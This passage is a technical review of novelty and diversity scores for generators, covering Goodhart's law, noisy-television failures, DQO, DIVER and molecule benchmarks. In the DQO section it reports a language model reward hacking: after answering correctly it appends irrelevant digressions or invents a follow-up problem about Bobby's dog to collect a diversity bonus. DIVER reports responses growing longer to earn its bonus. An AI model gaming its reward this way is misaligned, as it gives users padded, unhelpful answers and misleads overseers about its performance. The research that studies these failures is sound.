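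Forgetting may not always hurt a search. Gravina and colleagues suggest that returning to old positions might explain why surprise search succeeds, because a different program makes each return and may then go somewhere new, but they haven't tested this. If the score is meant to show whether an output is new, though, forgetting makes it less accurate.

### Generalising too well

The last row of the table above shows the opposite failure. When the predictor trains on A and B together, it learns the target's rule exactly. C and every other possible behaviour then score 0, even though the system has never produced C.

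Burda and colleagues discuss the objection that a predictor identical to the target would have no error on anything. They argue from their digit test that ordinary training doesn't generalise this far. But Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, found that the score still fades as the predictor improves. They also report that the score detects large changes in a game but almost entirely misses small ones.

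To solve this, they also train the target, so that it gives similar screens more distinct outputs. This makes the predictor's task harder, so the novelty score takes longer to fade. They compared three ways of training the target with the original method on ten games, using the same agent throughout. The table shows the average reward per episode for five of the games, where each increase in the game's score earns one point of reward.

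| Game | Random target | Trained targets (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5.33 | 7.76 to 8.87 |
| Gravitar | 6.63 | 4.73 to 10.05 |
| Venture | 11.18 | 9.54 to 11.36 |
| Private Eye | 2.41 | 3.79 to 6.44 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 |

Training the target clearly helped in some games, but in Gravitar two of the three methods did worse than a random target. The rewards are also only indirect evidence of the detector's accuracy, because an agent can explore better without a more accurate novelty score. A target that keeps changing can also cause errors. If its output for a familiar screen changes, the predictor is wrong about that screen until it learns the new output, so the screen gets a high novelty score again.

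### The noisy television

A detector can also mistake randomness for novelty. In a thought experiment called the noisy television problem, an agent earns a reward whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. It finds a television showing static and never leaves, because it can't predict the next frame however long it watches.

Random network distillation avoids one version of this problem. Its predictor only predicts the target network's output for the current screen, not what comes next. Suppose the agent repeatedly flips a coin. It can't predict the result, but it sees only two screens, heads and tails. The predictor soon learns the target's output for both, and the score falls towards zero.

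Griesbach and D'Eramo describe a harder version, in which the television shows an endless series of unique images. Each image is new, so random network distillation can keep rewarding the agent for watching. The score falls only if the predictor learns enough about such images to be accurate on ones it hasn't seen.

Something similar may have happened in Pitfall, where no method in the table above earned any reward. The game has many rooms that look alike, with creatures that blink or move at random. Pecháč and colleagues think the agents treated this noise as novelty. But rewards in Pitfall are also extremely rare, which could explain the failure by itself.

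### Learning progress

Learning progress is a reward for a fall in prediction error instead of for the error itself:

$$LP_t = e_{t-1} - e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the error at time $t$. Suppose an agent can either press a button that always turns on a light or flip a fair coin. It first gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. With practice, it becomes more confident about the light but can't improve on 0.5 for the coin. The table shows its squared errors.

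| Attempt | Error for light | Progress for light | Error for coin | Progress for coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0 |

In principle, rewarding an agent for learning progress solves the noisy television problem. The agent would practise with the light until it had little left to learn, and would have no reason to flip the coin, whereas an agent rewarded for its prediction error would prefer the coin from the second attempt on.

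In practice, the reward from static depends on how the agent measures its progress. Suppose each frame of static is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best prediction is always 0, with an average squared error of 1. If the agent averages its error over 100 frames at a time, two consecutive averages typically differ by about 0.2 by chance. If falls in error are rewarded and rises aren't penalized, the static yields an average reward of about 0.08 per comparison forever, which is more than the light yields after the second attempt. Averaging over 10,000 frames reduces this false reward to about 0.008, but takes a hundred times as many observations.

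An agent has to measure its progress on observations that it hasn't just learned from. If it compares its error on the same frame before and after learning from it, it appears to make progress on every frame, even when it gets no better at predicting the next one. For example, if the agent moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each number it sees, its squared error on that number falls by 19%.

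Burda and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on learning progress are meant to avoid the noise problem, but say that these methods tend to need a lot of computation. They didn't test one, so their results don't show how well such methods work.

Learning progress also measures something different from novelty. A new output scores as low as static if the model can't yet learn anything from it, which is a false negative. Forgetting can cause false positives, because an agent that forgets how the light works can make the same progress again by relearning it.

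### Frozen and updated references

In most of the designs above, at least part of the detector keeps learning, so an output becomes less novel as the system repeats it. The alternative is to freeze the detector and compare every output with the same point in the past.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, used a frozen reference to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. They first trained the model on worked solutions to logic puzzles and saved a copy as the reference. They then trained it further on puzzles with reinforcement learning and tested it on mathematics problems, which neither stage had included. One version received a reward only for solving the puzzles, and the other also received a novelty bonus for correct solutions only.

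The bonus depends on how improbable a solution is according to the saved copy. For each solution, the researchers find the 100 tokens that the copy considers least likely and average their negative log-probabilities to get a score $s$. They then compare this with the other correct solutions to the same puzzle:

$$\text{bonus} = 0.1 \times \text{clip}\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sigma},\, -2,\, 2\right)$$

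Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of those correct solutions, and "clip" limits the result to between −2 and 2. The score uses only 100 tokens because a solution can be about 25,000 tokens long, and most of those tokens are predictable whatever the approach. Averaging over all the tokens made the scores of solutions to the same puzzle vary less than a tenth as much.

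On 100 hard mathematics problems, the version with the bonus solved 36 at least once in 32 attempts, and the version without it solved 29. Sixteen problems were solved only by the first version and nine only by the second. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Each version also had only one full training run, so the result is promising but far from conclusive.

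Reinforcement learning without the bonus had cut the number of tentative ideas the model proposed per solution by 70% and the number of failed ideas it abandoned per solution by 80%. With the bonus, the model abandoned failed ideas as often as it had before reinforcement learning. The researchers believe this explains the gain. But on the 16 problems that only the model trained with the bonus solved, just 3 of the 24 successful attempts contained the specific patterns of proposing and abandoning ideas that they looked for.

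They chose a frozen reference because an updated one would assign a new approach a higher probability as the model adopted it, weakening the bonus for that approach. For example, if the model produces eight correct solutions to a puzzle, some direct and some that backtrack, the frozen copy always assigns a lower probability to backtracking, while the updated reference assigns a lower probability to whichever approach is currently rarer.

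| Current solutions | Approach | Bonus with frozen reference | Bonus with updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 direct, 1 backtracking | Direct | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| | Backtracking | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 1 direct, 7 backtracking | Direct | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| | Backtracking | +0.04 | −0.04 |

At first, both references favour backtracking. Once most solutions backtrack, the frozen reference penalises the only direct solution, even though that solution is now unusual. The updated reference rewards it instead, because it tracks what is currently rare, but this could bring the direct approach back and eventually make backtracking rare again. A frozen reference avoids this cycling but can keep rewarding a change that is no longer new.

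The study didn't train a version with an updated reference, so it doesn't show whether updating the reference works better than keeping it fixed. In a smaller pilot, the researchers tried a bonus that encourages less predictable output in general and needs no reference model. At its best, the model trained with this bonus solved 28% of the mathematics problems, matching the novelty bonus, but its results got worse after the fifth training step. Training with the novelty bonus remained stable through step 20.

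## What happens when the novelty score becomes the reward

When training or selection rewards a novelty score, high-scoring outputs become more common, including those whose scores overstate their novelty. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that observed statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control purposes. Goodhart's law is better known in Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

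### Four ways to lose the connection

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and its goal.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because an imperfect score contains random error, so picking the highest-scoring outputs also selects for errors that raise the score. If an embedding model mistakenly places one dull story far from the others, that story may rank first in a batch of a thousand.

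In extremal Goodhart, selecting for a high score leads to outputs unlike those on which anyone checked the score. Among ordinary stories, those with a larger embedding distance may have more original ideas, but the most distant texts are probably not stories. The robots that wandered across empty ground in the opened maze are another example. The relationship between score and novelty may have been an approximation that worked only in the familiar range, or the relationship itself may change outside that range.

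Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Inventive writers may have unusual ideas and also use unusual words, so rare wording can predict originality. But telling a generator to replace common words with rare ones raises the score without improving the ideas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with length. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting for those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

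Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. Suppose a publisher pays for every manuscript that scores above a novelty threshold, and some contributors run old stories through a paraphrasing program. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures caused by such incentives "cobra effects", after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

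A generator trained on a novelty score can fit more than one of these descriptions. If it learns to pad its answers, the failure is causal, and also adversarial if the generator counts as an agent with its own aims. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because in the simplest regressional case, selecting harder for a high score still produces more novelty.

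### How much of a high score is error

Suppose the score $M$ is the sum of true novelty $G$ and an independent error $\varepsilon$, where $G$ and $\varepsilon$ are normally distributed with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The error has a mean of zero, so $M$ and $G$ have the same mean, $\mu$.

For normal variables, the expected value of $G$ is a straight-line function of $M$, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of $M$. The error is independent of $G$, so the covariance is just $\sigma_G^2$, while the variance of $M$ is $\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Therefore

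$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = \mu + m] = \mu + m\,\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

When an output scores above the mean, on average only a fraction of the difference is true novelty. That fraction equals the share of the score's variance that comes from true novelty rather than error. If true novelty and error have equal variance, an output that scores 4 points above the mean is, on average, 2 points above it in true novelty, and the other 2 points are error.

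The table shows the effect of generating $n$ outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Both variances are 1, and all figures are averages relative to the mean.

| Outputs generated | Highest score | True novelty of that output | True novelty of the best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selecting from more outputs widens the gap between the selected output's score and its true novelty, but it also raises that true novelty. A noisy score is still worth using here, as long as nobody takes its top values literally.

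*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The correction shrinks every score towards the mean, which leaves their order unchanged if they all have the same error variance but can change it if some are more reliable than others. Suppose one erratic judge gives story A a score 3 above the mean, with an error variance of 3, and a large panel gives story B a score 2 above the mean, with an error variance of 0.5. If true novelty has a variance of 1, the expected novelty is 0.75 above the mean for A and 1.33 above it for B, so B is the better choice.

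If scores correlate with true novelty at $r$, an output that scores $z$ standard deviations above the mean is, on average, $rz$ standard deviations above the mean in true novelty. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, an LLM judge's ratings of papers correlated with reviewers' ratings at 0.159. If both sets of ratings were normally distributed, the paper the judge rated highest out of 1,000 would, on average, be only about half a standard deviation above the mean in the reviewers' ratings.

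### Rare but very large errors

Selecting for high scores can fail completely when the score's errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between score and goal becomes negative among the highest scores.

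An invented example shows how this can happen. True novelty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One score has a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The other score is exactly right for 999 outputs in 1,000, but a formatting fault adds 10 points to the remaining one. The table gives the average true novelty of outputs that score above a threshold.

| Threshold | Normal error | Rare fault |
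|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.00 |

Mild selection works better on the score with the rare fault than on the score with normal error, but strict selection on the faulty score accepts almost only faulty outputs, whose true novelty is average. Someone running an ordinary validation study would choose the wrong score, because the faulty one correlates with true novelty at 0.95 and the other at only 0.71. A fault that affects one output in a thousand barely changes a correlation.

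This error never exceeds 10, so a threshold well above 10 would start selecting for novelty again. A truly heavy-tailed error has no such maximum. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted outputs falls back to that of unselected outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit. Their proofs for selection by threshold assume independence, which they think real reward models violate.

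Their other results concern a common safeguard in reinforcement learning for language models, a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no increase in KL divergence. Suppose a particular faulty output has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing and a score of 100,000. Training that raises its chance to one in a thousand, and leaves the other 999 outputs as ordinary as before, adds about 100 to the average score but only about 0.013 to the KL divergence.

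Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models that rate responses for quality, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. That evidence doesn't cover novelty scores, whose tails depend on how outputs are compared. Squared distances across open ground have no upper limit. Cosine distance can't exceed 2 and the share of unseen n-grams can't exceed 1, so neither can have a heavy tail in the strict sense. But a limit is only partial protection, since the fault in the example was also limited and selection still failed at thresholds of 4 and 5.

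### Rewarding the volume of a group's embeddings

*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduced DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), which rewards a language model for diversity rather than novelty, that is, for giving varied answers to the same prompt.

For each prompt, the model writes $k$ responses, normally four. An embedding model turns each response into a vector of length 1, and the dot products between the vectors form a matrix $L$. Its determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. In two dimensions, two vectors span a parallelogram, which has the largest area when they are at right angles and none when they coincide. DQO maximises

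$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i) + \alpha \ln\det(L + \gamma I)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

Here $r(y_i)$ is the quality reward for response $i$, $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity and the last term is the KL penalty. $I$ is the identity matrix, and its weight $\gamma$ is normally 1. Without the identity term, two identical responses would make the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity, which destabilises training.

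A simpler reward would be the average distance between pairs of responses, but responses that form two distant clusters can maximise it. The table compares four groups of four responses.

| Group of four responses | Average cosine distance | det(L) | det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Two identical pairs, at right angles | 0.67 | 0 | 9 |
| Two identical pairs, in opposite directions | 1.33 | 0 | 5 |
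| All four at right angles | 1.00 | 1 | 16 |

The average distance is highest for the two opposite pairs, although that group contains only two different responses. Both determinants are highest for the four different responses. However, the determinant treats opposite directions as no more varied than identical ones. This probably matters little in practice, because text embeddings seldom point in opposite directions.

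The researchers tested both rewards by training a model to recommend a city to visit. They then asked each trained version 100 times.

| Reward | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven other cities once each |

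As expected, two cities dominated when the reward used average distance. Rewarding the determinant produced 11 cities instead of four, but seven of them appeared only once. If all cities are treated as completely different from each other, the Vendi scores of the three sets are 1.1, 3.0 and 4.6. The determinant therefore did better, but by less than the number of cities suggests, and the comparison used only one prompt.

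DQO also worked on larger tasks at its normal settings. The main diversity measure here is distinct-4, the share of four-word sequences that are unique across ten responses. On Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, distinct-4 was 0.69 with DQO and 0.64 with a quality reward alone. Average quality, as rated by a reward model, was also slightly higher with DQO (5.92 against 5.65). On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the DQO model solved about as many problems in one attempt as a model trained without the diversity term (76.3% against 76.8%), and more when given ten attempts (91.2% against 87.9%).

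The researchers also asked people and GPT-4o-mini to compare the diversity of the two models' responses to 18 prompts. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, people gave DQO an average of 0.66 and GPT-4o-mini gave it 0.67. The paper calls the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.41. GPT-4o-mini therefore agreed with people about which model was more diverse overall, but its scores only weakly predicted theirs on individual prompts.

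### When diversity outweighs quality

The identity matrix was meant to stabilise training, but its weight also determines how much the model gains from being different. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.1 had a large effect on Dolly.

| Task | α | Identity weight | Distinct-4 | Quality, one response | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 1.0 | 1 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| Dolly | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
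| Dolly | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 6.38 |
| Dolly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 6.04 | 8.75 |
| GSM8K | 1.0 | 1 | 0.42 | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| GSM8K | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 73.3% | 93.9% |
| GSM8K | 2.0 | 1 | 0.54 | 76.7% | 92.7% |
| GSM8K | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 63.5% | 91.3% |

With $\alpha$ at 1.0, halving the weight raised diversity on Dolly without reducing quality. Cutting it to 0.1 raised distinct-4 to 0.96, but average quality fell from 6.56 to 3.44. Someone tracking only diversity would have seen steady improvement. The paper elsewhere gives a quality score of 5.92 instead of 6.56 for the normal settings, so small differences in quality mean little. That discrepancy is far too small to explain the fall to 3.44.

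The formula shows why the fall was so sharp. In training, each response earns credit for the diversity that the group would lose without it:

$$\text{credit}_i = \alpha \ln\frac{\det(L + \gamma I)}{\det(L_{-i} + \gamma I)}$$

where $L_{-i}$ is the matrix without response $i$. The researchers divide the quality rewards by an observed maximum, so an excellent response earns about 1. Suppose a useless one earns 0, and $\alpha$ is 1.

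| Identity weight | Excellent response, one of four identical | Useless response, at right angles to the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.22 = 1.22 | 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 | 0 + 0.41 = 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 1 − 2.02 = −1.02 | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 |

At weights of 1 and 0.5, the excellent copy still gets a higher reward than the useless but different response, but at 0.1 the order reverses. Real responses fall between these extremes, but the pattern matches the results on Dolly, where quality held up at 0.5 and collapsed at 0.1.

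How much weight is too much depends on the task. On Dolly, which tests general instructions, raising $\alpha$ to 2.0 with the normal identity weight lowered quality from 5.92 to 5.42, below the score of the model trained on quality alone. On GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, even an $\alpha$ of 5.0 did no harm, and single-attempt accuracy was 77.7%.

### Solving the problem and then changing the subject

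The quality reward in those tests came from a model that reads the whole response. On GSM8K, the researchers also tried the usual reward for mathematics, which checks only the final answer. With that reward, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text.

One prompt asked how many coins a girl had. The model correctly answered 110, then started on a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The checker had already found the answer, so the extra text could not reduce the quality reward. The embedding covered the entire response, so adding a different digression to each response moved their embeddings further apart. This is reward hacking, because the extra text earned reward without giving the reader another way to solve the problem.

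The researchers then multiplied the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that text on another subject would earn less. The model exploited this reward too. After correctly calculating that a man called Bobby spends five hours a week on lunches and breaks, it invented a second problem about how long Bobby walks his dog. The new problem shares a name and a style with the prompt, which is enough for high similarity, but it doesn't help answer the question.

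The padding didn't occur when a reward model judged the whole response. Chen and colleagues therefore consider a reward for the final answer alone inherently vulnerable in this setting, and they list the need for a reward model as a limitation of DQO. A reward model can also have errors that training exploits. Embedding only the text before the final answer would prevent this padding, but the model might learn to digress before the answer instead.

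### One extra carbon atom

A generator can also exploit a novelty score without any training. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues showed this for molecules in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* with a deliberately useless program called AddCarbon. It takes a known molecule, written as a string of characters, and inserts one carbon atom at a random position, so ethanol (CCO) can become propanol (CCCO). The program returns the result if it is a valid molecule that isn't in the training set.

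They tested it on GuacaMol, a standard benchmark introduced by Brown, Fiscato and colleagues (2018). Its novelty metric is the share of generated molecules that don't match any training molecule exactly. Two other metrics compare the generated molecules with the training data as a whole, one by their chemical properties (KL divergence) and one by features from a neural network (FCD, the chemical counterpart of FID). All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, gives these results.

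| Metric | Random sampler | LSTM | VAE | Graph MCTS | AddCarbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.870 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Uniqueness | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Novelty | 0.000 | 0.912 | 0.974 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| KL divergence | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.522 | 0.982 |
| FCD | 0.929 | 0.913 | 0.863 | 0.015 | 0.871 |

The random sampler returns training molecules unchanged, so it scores 0 for novelty. AddCarbon adds one carbon to a training molecule, which raises the novelty score to 1 and lowers the FCD score by only 0.058. Its novelty score is always perfect because it discards any molecule already in the training set. Its FCD score was higher than that of every generator in the study except the LSTM, a neural network that writes molecules one character at a time. In *Molecular generation by Fast Assembly of (Deep)SMILES fragments*, a program that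 builds molecules from fragments scored 0.702 for novelty and 0.814 on FCD, both lower than AddCarbon's scores.

Renz and colleagues blame the permissive novelty metric. They recommend also measuring the probability a generator assigns to real molecules left out of its training data. AddCarbon would do badly on that test because it can't produce anything more than one carbon away from a molecule in its training data.

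Exact matching is still in use. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can rebuild AI tools for biology, counts a molecule as novel if it doesn't appear in the supplied data. The paper warns that novelty in this sense doesn't demonstrate extrapolation beyond the training distribution or useful biological activity.

Stricter representations catch more trivial variations. *MolHIT* (2026) counts new scaffolds. A scaffold consists of a molecule's rings and the links between them, without the side chains. Toluene and ethylbenzene differ by one carbon in a side chain, so they have the same scaffold and the second wouldn't count as new. But inserting a carbon into the ring of cyclohexane produces cycloheptane, which has a different scaffold, so AddCarbon could still earn some credit.

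*Prospective de novo drug design with deep interactome learning* also measures the distance to the most similar training molecule. It lists the small substructures in each molecule and calculates the share that the two don't have in common. If 45 substructures occur in at least one of the molecules and 36 occur in both, the distance is 1 − 36/45 = 0.2. A small edit to a training molecule then gets a low score instead of the maximum. The distance can also be zero for two different molecules if they contain the same listed substructures, and the score would then miss a new molecule.

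### Which part of the score failed

Changing one part of a novelty score at a time can show which part causes a failure. AddCarbon's outputs count as novel even though the molecules it edits are already in the reference set. A larger set would catch only the edited molecules it happened to contain, while a coarser representation or a graded distance would lower the scores of most of them. The failure therefore comes from requiring an exact match on a detailed representation. The benchmark also checked realism, but near-copies of real molecules pass that check easily.

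A different problem, the comparison rule, caused the two cities to dominate. When the researchers switched from average distance to the determinant, the recommendations became more varied, even though the embeddings, the other responses and the quality reward stayed the same.

If a model trained with DQO recited four famous stories, they would differ from each other, and a reward model would probably rate them highly. The problem would be the reference set, because only a comparison with existing literature would reveal the copying. The paper doesn't report any test for this.

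The digressions in the arithmetic answers did make the responses differ, so a better embedding or a larger reference set might not have removed the reward for them. The problem was that the reward included no penalty for irrelevant text. Similarly, the noisy television shows an endless series of unique images, each new but useless to the agent. The researchers tried to fix the arithmetic problem by using prompt similarity to measure relevance, but their embedding couldn't distinguish a relevant text from one on a similar subject.

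Renz and colleagues also developed a way to detect some of these failures during optimisation. They split the data in half and trained classifiers to predict whether a molecule acts on a biological target. One classifier's score was the reward. Two others served as controls, the second trained on the same half with a different random seed and the third trained on the other half. They ran three generators on three targets, ten times each. The rewarded score always rose faster than the control scores, and the third classifier's score sometimes stopped rising or fell. The gap was larger for the third classifier than for the second, so the generators exploited peculiarities of the data more than those of the individual classifier.

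The same method could work for novelty. If training rewards distance in one embedding space, scoring the outputs with a second embedding model can show whether the gains depend on the first model's peculiarities. Comparing the outputs with earlier work that the reward didn't use can show whether the generator has only moved away from the items in the reward's reference set. If the rewarded score keeps rising after these control scores level off, the generator is probably exploiting errors in the reward. But a problem about Bobby's dog would probably be far from the other responses in any embedding space, so the novelty scores could all rise while the answers got worse.

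## Rewarding novelty only when the output is also good

A generator rewarded only for novelty can earn more reward by producing worse output, so most training methods also reward quality. The outcome depends on how they combine the two scores. Common choices are a weighted sum, a product, a harmonic mean and a quality gate, which gives credit for novelty only to outputs that pass a quality test.

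### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose quality $q$ and novelty $n$ both run from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean is $2qn/(q+n)$, and the gate rewards an output with its novelty score if its quality is at least 0.60.

| Output | Quality | Novelty | Equal-weight sum | Product | Harmonic mean | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 |
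| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.095 | 0.18 | 0 |

The three have nearly the same sum, because a gain in novelty makes up for an equal loss of quality. Raising the weight on novelty from 0.5 to 0.6 puts the nearly worthless C first with 0.61, ahead of B with 0.55 and A with 0.48.

The product and the harmonic mean of quality and novelty both favour B. The harmonic mean equals the product divided by the average of the two scores, so it penalises unbalanced outputs more. For example, the product ranks an output with a quality of 1.00 and a novelty of 0.40 above one that scores 0.62 on both (0.40 to 0.38), while the harmonic mean ranks the balanced output higher (0.62 to 0.57).

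The scale of the scores matters too. If a different embedding model halved every novelty score, the equal-weight sum would rank A clearly first, with 0.50 against 0.41 for B. The ranking by product would not change, since halving one factor halves every product.

The gate rejects B and C. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would admit B, which would then beat A, 0.55 to 0.20. A gate's quality score therefore needs to be accurate near the threshold, but its accuracy elsewhere matters much less.

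### Scoring originality and quality together

*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, uses the harmonic mean and measures originality as n-gram novelty relative to the model's own training data. It tests three families of models with public training data (OLMo, OLMo-2 and Pythia) on completing stories, writing poetry and solving practical problems with everyday objects.

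The "frontier" in the title is the best quality available at each level of originality. Larger models and post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, both moved the frontier outwards, mainly by improving quality. Replacing OLMo with OLMo-2 at the same 7-billion-parameter size also raised novelty, but by increasing originality. Prompts that asked for novelty or included novel examples had much smaller effects and often increased originality while lowering quality.

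An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. A higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Originality rose throughout this range, but the harmonic mean rose and then fell as quality collapsed. The best temperature differed between tasks.

The harmonic mean depends mostly on whichever score is lower, so the choice of n, the length of the word sequences used to score originality, partly determines what it measures. In the earlier version, the assistant version of OLMo averaged 0.85 for quality on stories, while its originality averaged 0.17 with four-word sequences and 0.68 with six-word sequences. At those averages, a small gain in originality raises the harmonic mean about 25 times as much as an equal gain in quality when n is 4, but about 1.6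 times as much when n is 6.

The comparison with human writing also needs care. On poetry, the same model scored 0.23 higher than the human reference lines at n = 5. Quality was almost equal (0.62 and 0.63), so the difference came from originality, which was 0.71 for the model and 0.36 for the human lines. Some of those lines were probably already in the corpus, in which case their low originality is weak evidence of how original the poets were. GPT-4o assigned the quality scores, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.62 with human ratings.

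Computer programs allow a firmer test of quality because researchers can run them. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies quality by novelty on 1,859 programming problems. Some problems require a model to combine ideas from different areas of programming, while others forbid the techniques used in an earlier solution. A program's quality is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, so a program that doesn't work scores 0 however novel it is.

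The novelty of program $u$ relative to an earlier program $v$ is

$$N(u,v) = \big(1 - \cos(e_u, e_v)\big) + \left(1 - \frac{|G_u \cap G_v|}{|G_u \cup G_v|}\right)$$

where $e$ is an embedding and $G$ is the set of four-character sequences in a program. The researchers took two precautions against superficial edits. They chose an embedding model designed to ignore differences in syntax, and they added the second term so that a lightly edited copy would score lower than a program with different text. They also ran robustness checks on superficial edits and on length.

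The second term can still reward a trivial variation. Renaming a variable so that `return sum(x)` becomes `return sum(y)` leaves eight of the ten four-character sequences unchanged. The two versions contain 12 distinct sequences in total, so the term is 1 − 8/12 = 0.33 even though the program behaves the same. The effect is smaller in a long program that rarely uses the renamed variable.

On a sample of solutions, the benchmark's creativity ranking had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the experts' ranking. Larger models wrote more working programs, but their programs were more similar to the earlier solutions. Multiplying quality by novelty can hide this change, because 0.8 × 0.5 equals 0.5 × 0.8, so it helps to report the two factors alongside the product.

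### Credit only for correct answers

Mathematics problems with known answers allow the same kind of gate during training. Most of the methods below build on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which a model answers each prompt several times. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

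*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVER, which adds a bonus for differing from the other answers in the group. One version compares wording. Another calculates the share of a solution's formulas that appear in no other solution, so a solution with one unique formula out of four scores 0.25. Only correct solutions receive the bonus. DIVER also caps the bonus and gradually reduces its weight during training.

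The researchers tested for reward hacking by changing which answers could earn the novelty bonus. When all answers or only wrong ones could earn it, responses became much longer, because long responses differed more from each other, and test performance fell severely. Adding a length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor, so removing the visible symptom of hacking need not restore performance. Restricting the bonus to correct answers avoided both problems, which is direct evidence for rewarding novelty only when the output is also good.

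The paper also offers a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but under its formula, a finished solution's total bonus is its diversity score, discounted for length. The more unusual of two equally long correct solutions therefore earns more. In practice, the safeguard is the correctness condition, which prevents any wrong answer from earning more than a correct one.

A version of DIVER that used both diversity measures averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 40.7 for a GRPO baseline. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, it averaged 58.8 and the baseline averaged 55.2. With 32 attempts per problem, DIVER solved 50% of the 30 problems from a 2025 competition, which was 6.7 points, or two problems, more than the strongest competing exploration method.

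*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares each correct solution with others in its group and with recent correct solutions to the same problem. The solution's bonus is its distance to the most similar of these, and wrong answers get no bonus. ExTra adds the bonus after GRPO calculates the advantages, whereas DIVER adds its bonus before.

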